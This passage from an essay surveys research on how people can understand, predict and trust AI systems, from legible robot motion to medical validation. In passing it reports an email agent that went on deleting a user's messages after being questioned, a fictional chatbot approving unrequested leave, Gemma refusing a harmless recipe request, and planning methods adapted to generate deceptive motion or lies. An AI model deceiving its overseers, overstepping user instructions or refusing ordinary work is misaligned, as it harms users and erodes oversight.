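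*The Model Says Walk* (2026) examines why models get this question wrong. The researchers required seven models to answer immediately, and six preferred walking however the question was phrased. The researchers then varied the distance and compared the car wash with a coffee shop, a trip that doesn't require a car. The preference for walking depended on distance in much the same way for both. The need to bring the car made driving somewhat more likely at every distance, but it did not determine the answer as it would for a person who had noticed it. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) reports the same mistake from Gemini and DeepSeek and attributes it to "salience bias", the tendency for an explicit number to outweigh an unstated requirement. A user who knows about this bias can state the requirement.

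AI models can also fail on questions that look familiar. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) altered 25 well-known logic puzzles so that the usual solutions no longer applied. Eleven leading models had been nearly perfect on the originals, but they did significantly worse than people on the altered versions and often confidently repeated the old solution. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tested models on trivially easy versions of famous puzzles and found that they did worse on these than on the originals. Judging difficulty by human standards would lead someone to expect the opposite, but the result makes sense given how often the original puzzles and their answers appear online. Developers may since have corrected these errors, but the car-wash mistakes of 2026 suggest that models can still follow a common pattern despite the one detail that makes a case different.

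### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind, think that people also need new words, because models have concepts that human vocabulary lacks. The clearest examples in their paper, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, come from games. In 2016 the program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in a game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol, and it went on to win. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo had recognised a general pattern for which human players had no concept. Other researchers later found unfamiliar chess concepts in AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters, which shows that people can learn some of the concepts they lack.

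Familiar words can hide such differences. Researchers at OpenAI found a unit in a neural network whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name as a reminder that it probably differs from human ideas of sentiment in ways nobody has worked out yet. New words are also easier to combine with ordinary language than paragraph-long descriptions are.

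To create a new word, the researchers add it to a model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent it. They train on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, so the word comes to mean whatever distinguishes the preferred responses from the rejected ones. In two of their experiments, they taught Google's Gemma model a human concept. In one, the model never met their length requirements when they used the ordinary word "ensure", but met them much more often when they used a new word instead.

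In another experiment, they tried to learn a concept from Gemma. They had it score its own responses, then trained a new word for "good" on the ones it scored highest and lowest. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one, but when asked for one that was extremely *not* good, it refused on safety grounds. Refusals were among the responses that Gemma often scored lowest, which hardly anyone would have guessed from the English phrase "not good". The effect was modest, though. On average, Gemma gave the "extremely good" responses 3.8 out of 5 and the "extremely not good" ones 3.2.

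Hewitt and colleagues argue that systems with superhuman abilities will widen the gap between human and machine concepts, because people do not yet have the concepts behind those abilities. Critics can argue that the gap will instead disappear as models improve. Chess may exaggerate the problem, because AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, while language models learn mostly from human writing and may pick up many human concepts from it. Another objection is that people can already describe any concept with enough existing words. The researchers accept that this may be possible, but they compare it to having to describe a house every time one wants to mention it.

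A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), had models explain in plain language what the new words meant to them. To check an explanation, the researchers put it into a prompt and measured whether it produced the same behaviour as the word. Some explanations included what they call "machine-only synonyms", words that people would see as unrelated to the new word but that affect the model similarly. These synonyms are good evidence that a model's associations differ from ours, and they may help people control it, but a user who learned one would still not know why it worked.

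### Models that teach people about themselves

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that models help people understand them. Interpretability researchers usually inspect a model's internal parts. In "agentic interpretability", the model instead talks with the user, builds a picture of what she knows, and uses that picture to improve her mental model of the AI. It takes the initiative, for example by clearing up a misunderstanding she has not noticed. In Wang and Goel's mutual theory of mind, each side also models the other, but agentic interpretability specifically aims to teach the person, and the model succeeds only if she learns.

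The paper's examples are hypothetical. In one, a chess model works out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions. It names a concept that no human player has, then sets puzzles that lead her towards it while she asks questions. In another, researchers alter a model's internal parts while asking it to explain what has changed, much as neurosurgeons talk to awake patients during brain surgery. If the model tried to deceive them, it would have to keep its story consistent with what they could see inside it.

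Kim and colleagues acknowledge that agentic interpretability depends on a cooperative model. They think direct inspection may be better when the stakes are high and the model might be deceptive, because a conversation can miss important behaviour. Conversations are also hard to evaluate, since each person's replies shape what the model explains next and no two people get the same lesson. The researchers suggest having the model write a summary that others can check, and measuring practical results, such as whether developers find faults faster. They do not report a trial of the whole method. A more basic problem is that even a model that teaches patiently may describe itself inaccurately.

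### Who should do the explaining

Van der Meulen and colleagues would leave much of the explaining to developers, but AI systems are harder to explain than earlier software. Hoefer (2025) points out in *Designing AI Systems for Mental Model Development* that designers traditionally understood the whole system and only had to communicate that understanding through the interface. A designer who builds a product on a language model does not fully understand the system, because the model may respond differently to similar requests and its training data is often secret. Developers can still tell users what they know, including what the system remembers, which tools it has and where it failed in testing.

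From February 2025, Article 4 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required companies that provide AI systems or use them professionally to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. These measures had to take account of what the staff already knew and the context in which they would use the systems. The law did not require companies to teach the general public, such as people using a chatbot at home.

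In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this duty as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws. Under the proposal, the Commission and member states would encourage companies to promote AI literacy, but companies would have no general obligation to do so. Parliament and the member states' governments could amend the proposal before adopting it, so a company's present duty depends on the text adopted in 2026. Even a binding duty would leave open what staff should learn. A general course on AI could satisfy an employer without helping staff predict how the particular system they use will behave.

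### Too little time, too many systems, too much change

Learning how an AI system reasons takes effort, and most people have other work to do. Adkins surveyed 101 adults for *What should I say?* (2024). Of the 89 who answered the question, 68 said they changed their phrasing to help AI understand them, and 60 of 89 said they had to think more systematically to communicate with it. Adkins argues that people have to keep revising their picture of the system while they talk to it, and that this effort does not fade as it does with a new acquaintance. But the survey did not measure effort, and people's habits may have changed as chatbots improved.

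Supporters of a theory of AI mind can reply that users already make this effort, often based on a bad theory. Hoefer studied 18 people using a calendar that turned spoken accounts of their day into entries. Some spoke in short, stilted statements because of their experience with Siri or Zoom's transcripts, although the system could generally handle long, rambling stories. The computer science students were the most cautious. A short demonstration might have saved them the trouble. The 50 examples that helped people predict Vicki also suggest that training can be quick. But Vicki had only 1,000 possible answers, and a language model's habits will take longer to learn.

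Another objection is that knowledge of one system may not apply to the next. Sharma and colleagues tested six coding agents that had similar scores, from 73% to about 80%, on SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of repairing software. In the unfamiliar languages, their average scores ranged from 11% to nearly 100%. Someone who had learned what to expect from one agent could have been badly wrong about another. This is a good reason to ask for a theory of each specific system, as van der Meulen and colleagues do. General knowledge can still help users decide what to check, such as rare tasks and altered versions of familiar ones. Hoefer recommends giving users a "sandbox", a safe place to experiment, with examples that show the system's limits.

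Systems also change, sometimes invisibly, because a developer can replace the underlying model without changing the interface. Users of early voice assistants tended not to discover later improvements because they had already decided what the assistants could not do. Dasey accepts that specific tips go out of date within months, so he would teach principles that apply to many systems. Students would use them to predict what a system will do, then check the result and work out why any prediction failed. The results for o1 give this approach some support, since a principle drawn from older models still predicted which ciphers would be harder. It did not predict how much better o1 would be at rare tasks, and users would have had to find that out by trying them.

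## The view that AI should be designed to be comprehensible

The main argument for putting the burden on the designer is that a designer can remove a confusing habit once, whereas every user would have to learn it. If a million people each need an hour to learn a chatbot's habits, that takes a million hours, some of which they must repeat when the developer replaces the model. The argument is strongest for users who will never take a course or read a manual. Even Van der Meulen and colleagues, who want people to learn how AI reasons, consider it the designer's task to let people and AI systems bridge the gap between them.

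AI researchers have often expected people to adapt to AI. According to *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on systems that account for people's expectations when planning, early AI needed "AI-aware" humans to make up for its limitations, and researchers should now aim for "human-aware" AI. The book accepts that an engineer debugging a system will take the trouble to learn how it works, but someone who meets a delivery robot in a hospital corridor has no reason to do so.

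Much of the precise work on comprehensible behaviour comes from robotics, where engineers can describe an action as a path and score it numerically.

### Predictable and legible behaviour

People who work side by side constantly predict each other's actions from their goals and infer their goals from their actions. Someone who knows that her colleague wants coffee expects him to put beans in the grinder, and if she sees him doing that, she infers that he wants coffee. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) defined a property of robot movement for each inference. Behaviour is predictable if it is what an observer who knows the goal would expect, so P(behaviour | goal) is high. It is legible if an observer can infer the goal early, so P(goal | behaviour so far) is high.

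Predictable and legible robot motion often go together, but they can conflict. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare them to handwriting. People write a diary in their usual scrawl, which is predictable because a friend would expect it. They write more carefully, and so more legibly, when someone else has to read the page.

To put numbers on this, Dragan and Srinivasa assume that observers expect a robot to move efficiently. They give each path a cost, C, such as its length, and treat costlier paths to a goal as exponentially less likely:

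P(path | goal) ∝ exp(−C(path))

The most predictable path is therefore the cheapest one that reaches the goal. To work out the goal from the movement, the observer uses Bayes' rule:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is how likely she thought the goal was before the robot moved. P(path so far | goal) is high if the movement is an efficient start towards that goal, and low if the robot would now have to take a long way round to reach it.

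Suppose a robot arm is reaching for the right-hand one of two cups that stand close together, and the observer thinks either cup equally likely. During the first part of a straight reach, the hand moves towards both cups. The movement fits both goals equally well, so she gives each a probability of 0.5. Now suppose the arm swings out to the right first, and that this start has a likelihood of 0.8 if the goal is the right cup and 0.2 if it is the left. Her belief in the right cup becomes

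(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

She knows sooner which cup to leave alone. But the curve is longer than the straight path, so someone who already knew the goal would find it less predictable. The numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on what the observer believed at first. If she had thought the left cup four times as likely as the right, the same curve would have raised her probability for the right cup only to 0.5.

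Dragan and Srinivasa tested their definitions on people with no experience of robots, who watched a simulated dot, a two-armed robot and a human. Legibility and predictability conflicted in practice, as the theory predicted. Their paper *Generating Legible Motion* (2013) reports that exaggerating the curve of a robot's path made its goal clearer up to a point, but that further exaggeration confused people and made them less confident that they knew what the robot was doing. Their planner therefore limits how far a movement can depart from the expected one.

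Software can be legible too. An email agent that moves messages into a folder called "To delete" before erasing them makes its goal clear while the user can still object. Like the robot's curve, this takes an extra step.

### Explicable behaviour and the suspicion of a fault

What an observer expects depends on what she believes about the system, and her beliefs may be wrong. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, call behaviour explicable if it is close to what the observer would expect, given her own picture of the system and a goal she knows. In symbols, the most explicable behaviour is

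τ* = argmin δ(τ, τ_E)

where τ is a sequence of actions the system could take, τ_E is the nearest sequence that the observer would expect, and δ is the distance between them, such as the difference in cost.

In one of their examples, a robot has to cross a grid to reach its goal. It has an arm that sticks out and might hit the wall, so it may do better to take a detour. An observer who does not know about the arm expects the robot to go straight to the goal, so the detour looks pointless.

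The vocabulary in this field is confusing because researchers define "predictable" differently. Dragan and Srinivasa use it to mean something close to "explicable" here, while Chakraborti and colleagues call a plan predictable if, after its first steps, the observer can see only one way for it to continue. By the second definition, a sensible plan can be unpredictable because several routes are equally good, and an odd plan can become predictable once the robot has started on it.

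Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, combined these properties in one model of the observer. They also added a possibility that earlier definitions had left out: the observer may conclude that she does not understand the robot at all, perhaps because it has malfunctioned. They represent this as an "unknown" model, under which every behaviour has the same small likelihood. Behaviour is explicable to the extent that the observer can still attribute it to one of the other models she has in mind:

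explicability ∝ Σ P(model | behaviour so far), summed over every model except the unknown one

This would explain why exaggeration stops working. Suppose the observer of the two cups starts with a probability of 0.45 for each cup and 0.1 for a fault, and assigns a likelihood of 0.05 to any movement by a faulty arm. After the gentle curve, she is 79% sure that the goal is the right cup and puts the chance of a fault at about 1%. Now suppose the arm swings so wide that the likelihoods fall to 0.02 for the right cup and 0.0004 for the left. If she considered only the cups, she would be 98% sure of the right one. Because she also considers a fault, she is only 63% sure of the right cup and puts the chance of a fault at 35%.

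An observer may also think of goals that the designer has not considered, which can make a movement designed to be legible ambiguous. Sreedharan and colleagues describe an office manager watching a robot fetch coffee. The designer assumes she is trying to tell whether it is going for the coffee or the mail, so the robot takes a path from which it can no longer reach the mail. But there is a waste bin in the same direction, and she may wonder whether the robot is going to empty it.

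### Explaining a plan instead of changing it

When a robot's best plan is not the one a person expects, its designers can have it choose a plan that makes sense to her, even if that plan is worse, or have it keep its own plan and explain it. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) developed the second option. Earlier planning systems mostly justified a plan using their own model of the task, which is little help to someone with a different model. Model reconciliation instead corrects the person's model just enough for her to see why the plan is best.

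Their example is the Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, since otherwise it may fall over. To carry a block to another location, it plans to pick up the block, tuck its arm, move and put the block down. A person who does not know about the robot's balance expects it to skip the tuck. If every step costs 1, she sees a plan that costs 4 where 3 would do. With π for the plan, M_R for the robot's model, M_H for the person's and C* for the lowest possible cost in a model,

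C(π, M_R) = C*(M_R), but C(π, M_H) > C*(M_H)

The program searches for the smallest set of corrections to her model that makes the plan optimal in the corrected model. Here the only correction needed is that the robot has to tuck its arm before it moves.

She still does not know that the robot's torso has to be low when it moves, or that tucking the arm lowers the torso automatically. She needs neither fact to accept the plan, but if she later learns only the first, the plan will look wrong again, because she will think the robot has failed to lower its torso. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no remaining difference between the person's model and the robot's can undermine it in this way. The Fetch could make its explanation monotonic by adding that tucking the arm lowers the torso. Designers have to decide whether a person needs a short explanation that she can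 absorb quickly or a longer one that will still hold when she learns more.

They also have to decide when to explain. The Fetch has little choice but to explain its plan, because the plan people expect could tip it over. In other cases, a planner can weigh the effort of explaining its plan against the drawbacks of a worse plan that people expect, an approach that *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* calls balanced planning. People who work with the same robot for months need fewer explanations as their mental models of it improve. If a visitor passes the robot only once, it may be better for the robot to take the route the visitor expects.

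Some evidence suggests that people find these explanations useful. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) reports that participants in studies that showed planning problems on maps understood the explanations and thought them necessary. But it questions whether an explanation needs to show that a plan is optimal. In hybrid systems, which combine continuous change with discrete events, no general algorithm can always find the optimal plan. There is also not always a single smallest explanation. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites a finding that people prefer some explanations to others that are equivalent in theory.

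The 2017 method also assumes that the robot already knows the person's model and that she can plan as well as it can. Other researchers have tried to use people's feedback to learn their expectations. In 2018, Chakraborti and colleagues doubted that a model learned from a crowd would suit an individual, since people's expectations about complex tasks can differ greatly. Their doubt weakens the argument that one design can serve millions of people, because those people have different mental models.

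With language models, the other half of the comparison is missing too. The Fetch's designers wrote down what each of its actions requires and changes. Nobody has such a list for a language model, so a program has nothing to compare with the user's beliefs to find the one fact she needs.

### Principles for systems that use language

Designers of language systems therefore rely on broader principles. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* distinguishes explanations that point at something both parties can see from those in words, which are more compact and easier to take in if both parties share the vocabulary. A chatbot can use words from the start. *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (2024) describes what people should want from a "thought partner", an AI system that helps them think. The system should understand the user's goals, beliefs and limitations, and both should work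 from an accurate, shared picture of the world. The user should also be able to understand the system, so it must act legibly and communicate in ways that people grasp intuitively.

Designers can make an AI system easier to understand by stating what it can and cannot do. A guidebook from Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR) recommends doing this when someone first uses a product, and preferably in the advertising. It offers a short script in which the designer names the product, its main benefits and its main limitations, then tells users how it will change and how they can help it improve. The guidebook's example of a hidden limitation is automatic photo tagging. The name suggests that the software recognises people as a person would, only faster, but it may find every picture of a friend's face and still miss those that show her from behind.

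Google PAIR's guidebook advises designers to explain a product's benefit rather than its technology, and to keep further detail for users who want it. Van der Meulen and colleagues instead want developers to explain how the system works, and another example in the guidebook supports them. People who sort their own email may assume that an AI product also considers what each message means, when it may go by the message's length or the time someone sent it. Knowing this lets users predict some of the product's mistakes, which they couldn't do if they knew only that it saves time. Technical detail is therefore worth including when it changes what a user would predict.

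A system can also show users how it has understood a request and what it is about to do. If an email agent displayed the rules it was following and the messages it was about to delete, a user could notice a missing rule before losing anything. Ashktorab, Bouneffouf and colleagues, in *Bridging the Gap*, would go further and let users see and edit the system's model of them. Someone who found that an assistant had classed her as a beginner could correct it, instead of trying to work out why its answers were so simple. Ashktorab and colleagues consider this essential to a mutual theory of mind, but they acknowledge that there is little research on how to show users this model or on whether doing so improves joint work.

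Designers also want systems to express uncertainty, so that users know which answers to check. The guidebook adds that when a system is uncertain or cannot complete a request, users should have a way to finish the task without AI. An expression of uncertainty is useful only if it varies with the risk of error. If every answer carries a warning, users cannot tell which ones are likely to be wrong.

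When a system behaves consistently, users can better predict from experience what it will do next. Ashktorab and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which people formed accurate mental models more easily when a system's errors followed a simple pattern without randomness. Google PAIR recommends "re-boarding", or introducing a product again when its behaviour changes enough for users to notice. This would partly address the complaint that developers replace models without telling anyone, although a developer may not know which of a new model's behaviours will matter to a given user.

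The last principle is that AI should not pretend to be human, and Google PAIR wants products to make it very clear that they aren't. It accepts that when a chatbot calls itself "I", this helps people see that they can simply talk to it, but warns that the word also leads them to expect near-perfect language skills. Today's chatbots come much closer to meeting that expectation than the voice assistants the guidebook mentions, such as Siri and Alexa. Expectations about a chatbot's memory and judgement now cause trouble more often.

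### What developers ask of their models

Some of these principles also appear in the documents AI companies publish about how their models should behave. The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 says Claude should be open about its reasoning and its confidence, and should behave the same way whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. Claude may keep some information to itself, but it must not deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely asks. When it helps develop other AI models, it should keep its work and those models understandable to people. The constitution also says Claude may need to take extra steps so that people can oversee what it does, because of its speed and skill.

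The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec have similar aims. They ask models to express uncertainty when it matters, and to state their assumptions or ask a question when a request is unclear. They also ask models acting on a user's behalf to limit side effects and tell the user about them.

These documents describe what the companies want, and a model can fall short of them. They also cannot cover everything a user needs to know. A model can report an assumption only if it has some record of making it. If compaction has removed an instruction, an agent that sincerely reports every rule it knows will omit that one. The developer of the product built around the model has to preserve such instructions or warn the user that they may be gone.

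### When expected behaviour hides the system

Critics can object that a system designed to meet people's expectations may hide how it really works. An explicable plan leaves the person's model of the system unchanged, even where that model is wrong. If a robot always acted as the person expected, she would learn nothing about its limits until it reached a situation where it could not. She might also be wrong about its goal. Chakraborti and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that a robot can follow an explicable and predictable plan while pursuing a different goal, provided that it also achieves the expected one along the way.

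The mathematics of legibility can also be used to deceive, because P(goal | behaviour so far) describes what an observer believes. A planner can use the same calculation to choose movements that raise the observer's belief in the true goal or in a false one. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extended the method to deception. Model reconciliation can also be used to deceive. In its original form, every correction to the person's model has to agree with the robot's own model. Without that restriction, the program can look for a false statement that would make the plan seem sensible. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* describes how to generate lies with model reconciliation and discusses cases where lying could benefit the team.

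A system can mislead people without anyone intending it. The book warns that users may be satisfied with a misleading explanation if it fits what they want to hear. Its hypothetical example is a company that is legally required to explain its decisions and uses GPT-3, an early language model, to write explanations that users will probably like. It therefore advises developers not to train systems on whether their explanations please people. The warning applies equally to newer models, because developers still train assistants partly on people's ratings and a more fluent model can make a misleading explanation more convincing.

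Hiding the handovers between bots can make an AI service feel simpler but its failures harder to understand. In *Expedient Assistance and Consequential Misunderstanding*, Weisz, Muller and colleagues (2024) tell a fictional story about Kelly, an employee who asks her company's personnel chatbot for help with an "FML" request, meaning a programme called First Market Leverage. The service looks like a single assistant, but it consists of several bots that lose information each time they pass her from one to another. One bot connects FML with disability leave and approves leave that she never asked for. Another then cuts off her computer access and orders her out of the building. Weisz and colleagues argue that users need to see the "seams", the points where one bot hands over to another, so that they can catch such mistakes.

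Supporters of comprehensible design can accept most of this, because the objection applies mainly to systems that conform to a user's false belief instead of correcting it. Conforming does little harm when a robot takes the expected side of a corridor, but it is dangerous when the user is wrong about what the system can do, what it remembers or what it is trying to achieve. In those cases, the designer should make visible how the system differs from what the user believes, even if the user finds it jarring.

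Explanations also need a standard other than the user's satisfaction. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* proposes soundness, a guarantee that the stated reason is the real reason for the decision. If a bank's system gives lack of collateral as its reason for refusing a loan, it should reverse its decision when the applicant provides collateral. An applicant can test this only once, on her own loan, but the bank can test it on thousands of invented applications before anyone applies, by changing the fact given as the reason in each one and checking whether the decision changes.

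## The view that tested reliability matters more than understanding

A bank can check its loan system's stated reasons by running thousands of invented applications. It can also test the system more directly, by comparing its decisions with what happened to past loans and counting the mistakes. If there are few mistakes, and they do not fall unfairly on one group, some researchers would say that neither the bank nor its customers need to know how the system reasons. On this view, people do not need a theory of AI mind, and designers do not need to make AI behaviour comprehensible, as long as someone has tested the system well enough.

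*On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) calls the medical version of this view the Validation View. It holds that a doctor may rely on an opaque AI system if the system has met the safety and reliability standards that apply to drugs and medical devices. The rival Explanation View holds that the doctor also needs to know why the system produced a particular output.

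### The argument from medicine

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still do not know for certain why lithium stabilises mood. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London based an argument about AI on gaps like these in medical knowledge. As Grote (2023) reconstructs it in *The Allure of Simplicity*, medicine and machine learning both produce powerful tools before anyone understands the causes behind them. Medical researchers deal with this by running randomised controlled trials, which assign patients to a treatment by chance so that other differences between the groups tend to even out. London would give AI systems the same kind of test and accept an opaque system that passed.

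In *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, Ratti and Zuchowski explain how AI systems resemble drugs. Researchers can link a drug to a benefit without having a theory that predicts the benefit or knowing what the drug does in the body. Similarly, an AI system that looks for cancer in scans relies on statistical patterns rather than a programmed theory of cancer, and nobody can follow how each group of pixels affects its answer.

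Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from patients with breast cancer, because their theory of the disease implied that this would make a recurrence less likely. Clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong. A doctor who chooses an AI system she understands over a more accurate one she doesn't may be making a similar mistake, and she will miss more diagnoses as a result.

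Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam called in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 for "thorough and rigorous validation" of AI in many different populations instead of explanations of single decisions. *The AI/ML Wars* (2022) quotes their comparison of AI with paracetamol, which doctors know from numerous trials to be safe and effective, although scientists still disagree about how it works.

Few patients have read those trials. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) argues that people trust paracetamol largely because they trust the regulators, hospitals and doctors behind it. If the public came to believe that a regulator had no interest in safety, its approval of a drug would no longer reassure people. Testing can therefore replace a user's understanding only if the user has good reason to trust the testers.

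### Whether understanding is worth pursuing for itself

The philosopher Maya Krishnan goes further in "Against Interpretability" (2020). Interpretability is, roughly, the degree to which people understand a model and its behaviour. According to Beisbart and Räz's *Philosophy of science at sea* (2022), Krishnan holds that people want interpretability to serve other goals, such as justifying their use of a model, finding out whether it discriminates, or combining its output with human judgement. She argues that people can describe these goals without mentioning interpretability and should pursue them directly. For instance, a company worried about bias in its hiring system could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the scores.

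Beisbart and Räz think this conclusion is hasty. Understanding may be valuable in itself, and it may also be useful for many purposes, as money is. Someone can list everything she wants to buy without mentioning money, but she will still need it, especially for things she didn't think to list.

Krishnan's argument is hardest to defend for faults that nobody thought to look for. One neural network predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true of the patients in the records, because hospitals usually sent those with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk. But a hospital that used the predictions to decide who could go home would have endangered patients with asthma. Testing the network against past records would not have revealed this danger, but a doctor who could read the model's rules would have noticed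 the strange effect of asthma immediately.

Defenders of testing reply that the network correctly predicted the risk under usual care. They say the danger came from using it for a different decision, so hospitals should test a system on the decision it will inform. This is good advice, but such a trial might have harmed patients before it revealed a problem that people could have found by reading the rules.

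Babic and colleagues use an invented case to argue that understanding is not enough for trust either. A transparent algorithm allocates donated organs fairly, except that it cuts a patient's chance of fair treatment by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. People who understood the algorithm would indeed trust it less, but they would also have found the fault, which a tester would find only by thinking to compare patients by their cars.

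Babic and colleagues want justifications instead of explanations. They distinguish the reason that moves someone to act from a reason that counts in favour of the act. An American appeals court reviewing a trial judge's decision usually asks whether her stated reasons are sound, not what really moved her. Similarly, a patient near the bottom of the queue for a kidney is owed a moral case for his position, such as other patients' greater need. An account of the algorithm's calculations would not give him one. A justification can settle whether a decision was acceptable, but someone who works with the system every day cannot use it to predict what the system will do next.

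### People are opaque too

In 2013, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The judge sentenced him to six years, relying partly on an algorithm's estimate of his risk of reoffending. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not find out how the algorithm had calculated his risk because it was proprietary. Yet judges make such estimates every day without explaining how. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) suggested that people tolerate this partly because they overestimate how well they understand other people's decisions.

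They ran three online experiments with about 400 people in each. Some participants read about a judge estimating a defendant's risk of reoffending, a recruiter assessing video interviews, or a radiologist diagnosing a disease from scans. Others read about an algorithm doing the same job. Half of each group immediately rated how well they understood the process, from 1 ("do not understand at all") to 7 ("completely understand"). The other half first had to explain the process in detail, writing "GAP" wherever they could not. Psychologists use this task to expose false confidence, because people often discover how little they understand something only when they try to explain it.

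| Decision | Person: rated at once | Person: explained first | Algorithm: rated at once | Algorithm: explained first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Video interviews | 5.92 | 3.74 | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosis from scans | 4.69 | 2.94 | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Participants who rated their understanding immediately thought they understood the judge better than the algorithm, by 1.39 points. Among those who had first tried to explain the process, the gap was only 0.19 points. The gap between the recruiter and the algorithm remained larger, at 0.80 points among those who had tried to explain the process and 1.77 among those who had not.

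Two further experiments looked for the cause. In one, Bonezzi and colleagues told some people that ordinary people are good at estimating a defendant's risk, and told others that ordinary people are bad at it. After having to explain the judge's process, the first group lowered their ratings of how well they understood it by 1.38 points, and the second group by only 0.48. The information did not significantly affect the drop in ratings for the algorithm. In the other experiment, people who first described how they differed from a radiologist rated their understanding of her at 3.25, compared with 4.17 for those who had not. The researchers conclude that people partly rely on a sense of how they would make the decision themselves, and assume that a judge or radiologist does it similarly.

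These results weaken the argument that AI must be transparent because human decision-makers are, but they do not show that people are as hard to predict as AI systems. The experiments measured how well participants felt they understood a decision, not whether they could predict one. Someone who cannot explain how a recruiter assesses a video may still guess correctly who she will hire, because the two of them have so much in common.

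Some philosophers conclude that demanding explanations from AI is a double standard when people seldom have to give them. Grote reports Günther and Kasirzadeh's reply that technical systems malfunction because of poor design choices, so people must be able to examine the technical details to correct them. This is a strong reason for engineers to understand a system, but a weaker one for users, most of whom could not repair it.

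### Trust through questioning

Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, and Simon Myers, a mathematician who works on genomics, take a milder position in an article for Warwick Business School. They agree that users do not need to see inside an AI system, but they want more from it than a good test record. They argue that people trust one another because others can justify what they do, respond to criticism and remain consistent, and that users should expect the same of AI. Users can ask a system for its reasons, change an assumption to see whether the answer changes, and confront it with something it said the day before.

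One objection is that a model's stated reasons may have little to do with what produced its answer. Chater and Myers reply that people also make up plausible reasons for their actions afterwards, without meaning to deceive. Human conversation still works because people question each other's reasons. Developers already try to make their systems fail before release, and Chater and Myers want this kind of questioning to continue for as long as people use the systems.

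They also acknowledge that the comparison has limits. People share a cognitive architecture and an evolutionary history, so it is safer to infer how a person thinks from the reasons she gives than to make the same inference about a language model. A system could also pass every check and still be unreliable, or be trying to deceive the user. They think research on the inner workings of AI still matters a great deal for safety.

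Questioning will catch a system that contradicts itself, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did over 3 + 5, but not one that makes the same mistake every time. Questioning also takes time. When Yue asked her email agent what it was doing, it was already deleting her messages, and it carried on.

### What a track record covers

Grote's main objection to London is that test results for AI do not carry over to new settings as well as results for drugs do. If a drug trial includes the relevant groups of patients, doctors can often expect similar effects outside the trial. An AI system may do worse at another hospital in the same city because the patients, the cameras or the way staff label data differ. Researchers call such differences "distribution shift". One system for detecting diabetic eye disease surpassed specialists during training, but when a hospital in Thailand used it, it could not grade many of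 the images because the lighting was poor.

Good test results can also hide that a system has learned the wrong thing. In 2021, researchers examined models that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many relied on irrelevant details, such as text on the image or the position of the patient's shoulders.

A little arithmetic shows how a sound test can give a misleading forecast. The error rate in a test is an average over different kinds of case:

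error rate = Σ (share of cases of each kind × error rate for that kind)

Suppose a system gets 1% of routine cases wrong and 30% of unusual ones. If 2% of the test cases are unusual, its error rate in the test is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 30%, or about 1.6%. In a workplace where 40% of cases are unusual, the same system will be wrong 12.6% of the time. Testing it on more cases in the original proportions would only make the 1.6% estimate more precise.

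A version of this problem arises with drugs. Ratti and Zuchowski point out that a trial always tests a molecule at a certain dose, on a certain schedule, in certain patients and for a certain outcome. The further a doctor departs from those conditions, the less she can rely on the result. She has to judge whether her patient is similar enough to those in the trial, but she knows what to compare because the research that established the treatment also identified factors that matter, such as age and other illnesses.

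Users of general-purpose AI have no such list. Yue's trial on the small inbox did not include conversations long enough to trigger compaction. She could have recognised this only by knowing how the agent worked, and testing is supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. The coding agents' scores on ordinary software poorly predicted their performance in unfamiliar programming languages. A user who relies on a track record still has to decide which new cases resemble the old ones, and people tend to judge this by human standards.

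### Wider tests and narrower systems

Supporters of testing can answer that these are failures of particular tests. Testers can include more hospitals, more kinds of request and deliberately difficult cases, and keep counting errors after release to notice when the cases change. The philosophers Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma would also consider how robust a system is, how well it has worked in earlier use and what experts know about it. Grote finds their conditions promising but too vague, because they do not specify how accurate or robust a medical system has to be.

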